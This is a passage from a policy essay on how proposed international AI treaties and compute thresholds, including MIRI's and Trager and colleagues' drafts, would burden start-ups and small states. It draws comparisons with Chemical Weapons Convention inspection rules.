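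Crossing the upper threshold adds little burden for the company. Inspectors must give five days' notice, normally stay no more than 24 hours, and may come at most twice a year under these rules. The company would be unlikely to turn down an order for another 50 tonnes to avoid these inspections. An AI agency could likewise require developers just above its lowest threshold only to file a short declaration and accept an occasional visit, and reserve the expensive tests for developers well above it.

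A site must declare long before it can be inspected, so inspectors already know which companies could soon cross the upper threshold. The small quantities protocol lacked this kind of warning until 2005.

The annual cap on inspections is meant to limit the burden on states, but it can burden firms more in countries where the industry is just beginning than in countries with many plants. For Schedule 3 sites and certain other chemical plants combined, a state can receive at most three inspections a year plus 5 percent of the number of sites it has declared, and never more than 20. A country with 20 sites can therefore receive four inspections, and one with 400 can receive 20. If every site were open to inspection and both countries received the maximum, a plant in the first country would have a one-in-five chance of being inspected that year, compared with one in twenty in the second.

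All of these thresholds depend on the danger of the chemical, not the size of the company, so a small firm working with a very toxic chemical has duties at 1 kilogram. The equivalent for AI would be a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological or chemical data. The chemical thresholds can stay the same for decades because a tonne of phosgene is as poisonous now as it was in 1997, but the thresholds in an AI treaty will have to change over that time.

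### What the AI proposals offer small developers

The proposals range from a page of principles to a full draft treaty. OpenAI's short *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) called for an authority like the IAEA that could inspect, audit and restrict any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. OpenAI gave no figure for the threshold below which developers would be exempt, and did not say who would review it, what oversight would cost developers or when the rules would end. It also suggested capping how much the most advanced AI could improve each year. Like the growth limits in the SAFE AI Act, such a cap could preserve the leader's advantage.

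Trager and colleagues would leave national regulators to deal with developers, so those regulators would make most decisions about fees and small firms. The proposal does more for small states than for small firms. The international body could monitor firms for states that wanted this, and it or another organisation would share safe AI technology. States without leading developers would have seats on the international body's board.

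*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It relies on national regulators to run a licensing system and says they should be independent of political decisions. *Local detours on a narrow path* doubts that they would be, citing China's regulation of technology, finance and energy. A regulator that takes political orders can harm entrants by approving a favoured company quickly and delaying its rivals.

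Two draft treaties set thresholds far below those in national law. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would ban AI systems above 10^24 operations and regulate those above 10^21. Developers of systems between the two thresholds would have to show that they followed suitable safeguards, which might include risk assessments and outside audits. At the 2024 price used earlier, about $8 million for 10^25 operations, a training run of 10^21 costs around $800. A $50,000 audit would cost more than 60 times as much as the training.

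The other draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs above 10^22 operations (about $8,000) would need approval, and smaller runs would be free of oversight. For existing models, the draft would ban further training above 10^23 operations.

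Below those limits, a start-up could still do a good deal. The medical start-up in the section on the EU, which fine-tuned an open model with 4.2 × 10^20 operations, would need no approval as long as somebody had trained the original model before the treaty took effect. But a company that wanted to train even a small model from scratch would have to do the following:

- give the treaty's technical body its training code and supervised access to all its data
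- use only methods on an approved list
- obtain written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, who must be physically present

The draft sets no deadline for the inspectors' decision, so an American start-up could lose months because a Chinese official withheld approval, and a Chinese start-up could be delayed in return. The approved list may harm entrants even more, because a newcomer with little money usually needs a new and better method to compete, which would not be on the list. Scher and colleagues deliberately restrict methods because better ones would let developers build dangerous models with less compute.

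The draft provides exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology, whatever the developer's size. The governments on the agency's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would fund its regular budget, so that budget would not depend on licence fees. The treaty would have no end date, but its members would hold a review conference every three years.

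A ban on large training runs would also protect the current leaders from new competitors. The draft is meant to preserve the use of existing AI, so xAI could presumably keep selling Grok-3, which was trained with about 460 times the proposed compute limit, while no newcomer could train a model to match it. The EU's exemption for systems already on the market gives a similar advantage, but only until their developers redesign them. Scher and colleagues accept large economic costs because they think the alternative may be extinction. Readers who share that view will not object much to protecting xAI's sales, but governments could reduce the advantage by requiring the owners of such models to license them to competitors on equal terms.

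### Start-ups in countries without leading firms

In 2022, the United States and China together received about 70 percent of the private AI investment in the 15 countries with the most, according to figures that Trager and colleagues reproduce. A firm elsewhere that wants to challenge the leaders depends on a government with less influence over an international agency and less experience regulating AI.

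Fixed compliance costs also fall on states. Suppose a competent AI regulator costs $10 million a year. A country with 100 developers spends $100,000 for each of them, while a country with two spends $5 million for each. The second country may not seek certification, and both of its developers would then lose access to the main markets, however careful they were. The monitoring service that Trager and colleagues suggest would address this problem, because the agency would in effect certify large states and supervise firms itself in small ones.

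Other states might seek certification but apply the rules as loosely as they could to attract developers. If one certified state issued a licence in a month for $500,000 and the others took ten months and charged $5 million, developers would have good reason to move there. Entrants would benefit at first, because they need speed most. But if the agency then withdrew the state's certificate, the import ban would apply to every developer in the country at once. A large company could move its work to a subsidiary elsewhere, while a start-up with one office might not survive.

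The agency could lower this risk by judging states on their results as well as their laws. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, assesses countries on 11 outcomes. An AI agency could also suspend the approval of individual developers before decertifying a state. That would require some power over firms, which is another reason to combine the two designs.

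Direct licensing would prevent developers from choosing the most lenient member state, but not from moving to a country outside the treaty. Either design would therefore need trade restrictions. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, allows its members to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with each other. Members had three years before this restriction took effect. An AI treaty could give countries that join late a similar transition period, provided it did not cover their most powerful data centres.

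### Changing a threshold by treaty

A threshold written into the main text of a treaty may never change. Scher and colleagues note that countries have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or formally amended the Outer Space Treaty. They also cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls each year to a third of what it was. If that continued for five years, the usual interval between reviews of the nuclear treaty, developers could match a model that now takes 10^24 operations with about 4 × 10^21. Scher and colleagues' draft would not require approval at that level.

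The chemical convention makes technical changes easier to approve than amendments, and its members have used this flexibility to help small users. They normally have to announce transfers of the most dangerous chemicals 30 days ahead, but they dropped the waiting period for transfers of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical or diagnostic use. An AI treaty could likewise put its thresholds in a technical annex, where they would be easier to change.

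Under the institute's draft, the agency's director-general could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The agency could therefore tighten the rules quickly, but relief for start-ups is rarely urgent for security, so it would nearly always have to go through the ordinary procedure, in which either the United States or China could block it.

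The draft lets the Executive Council amend the treaty without a vote of all member states. Other governments could suggest amendments and attend the review conferences, but the council could ignore them. If a French start-up needed a higher threshold, its government would have to persuade both Washington and Beijing, where the firm's largest competitors have the most influence. Unless the council admitted more members, a threshold review would offer little protection to entrants outside the United States and China.

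If every state had a vote, the leading states would probably refuse to join, because most countries have no frontier developer and could vote for strict rules whose burden fell on others. One compromise would let a large majority change thresholds, provided it included at least one state with leading developers and several without.

### Expertise and money from the leading firms

Any agency would have to learn from the companies it oversees because, as Trager and colleagues observe, a few private organisations hold most of the knowledge needed to write AI standards. Two of the proposal's 12 authors worked at Microsoft, which illustrates the difficulty, although their design gives Microsoft no obvious advantage. National regulators have the same problem, but a large country can hire experts who have left its own companies. Small member states would have few people able to tell whether a proposed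 test suited only the leading developers.

The agency could take the companies' advice without giving them control. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives equal voting power to environmental, social and economic members. An AI agency could reserve seats for small developers and independent researchers on the committees that choose its tests. The IAEA guarantees board seats to the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. This helps to keep powerful states in the organisation, but the same rule for AI would favour the countries where the incumbents are based.

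Fees would make the dependence worse. If five developers paid equal shares of 75 percent of an agency's budget, each would supply 15 percent, and the agency could lose that income by suspending one developer's licence. It could also be slow to license newcomers that threatened those firms' business. Government contributions would avoid this conflict but shift influence to the governments that pay most, which would also hold the vetoes under the institute's draft. An agency would be safer with contributions from all its members and a reserve large enough to cover the loss of any one contribution.

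### Would fewer developers be easier to watch?

Some of the features that make the AI industry hard to enter also make it easier to control. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. They also estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict. This reasoning could easily lead to the view that governments should keep the number of frontier developers small, even if that protects incumbents.

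An agreement seems easier to verify with fewer developers. If each developer had a 2 percent chance a year of breaking the agreement without the inspectors noticing, the chance of at least one hidden violation in a year would be about 10 percent with five developers and 64 percent with 50. The same inspectors could also spend ten times as long on each developer if there were five instead of 50.

But the calculation assumes that a developer's chance of cheating successfully does not depend on the number of developers. A company that is one of three may be so important to its government that nobody dares to suspend its licence. Inspectors would also find it harder to recognise unusual behaviour with fewer companies to compare, and fewer rivals would have a reason to report it. Howard's warning that licences would concentrate power applies here too, since three companies in charge of the most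 capable AI would have great influence over the governments supposed to control them.

Scher and colleagues argue that without an agreement, power could become so concentrated that perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligent system. This is an argument for stopping such systems altogether, and it does not support letting a few companies build them.

Inspectors also need to watch chips more than companies. The institute's draft would require every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspection. If the agency could not monitor all of a country's chips, it could order the country to move them into fewer buildings. If fifty developers rented computers in the same ten buildings, inspectors would have no more buildings to visit than if five did. They would have more training runs to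 examine, but these would mostly be small if the treaty banned the largest.

Moving the chips into declared facilities would still give the owners of those facilities more power. A start-up with 24 such chips in its own office would have to move them or rent computing elsewhere, quite possibly from a cloud company that also develops AI. The treaty could require declared facilities to serve all approved developers at the same prices and on the same terms. Inspectors would already be checking how the chips were used, so they could also check whether a facility kept its owner's competitors waiting.
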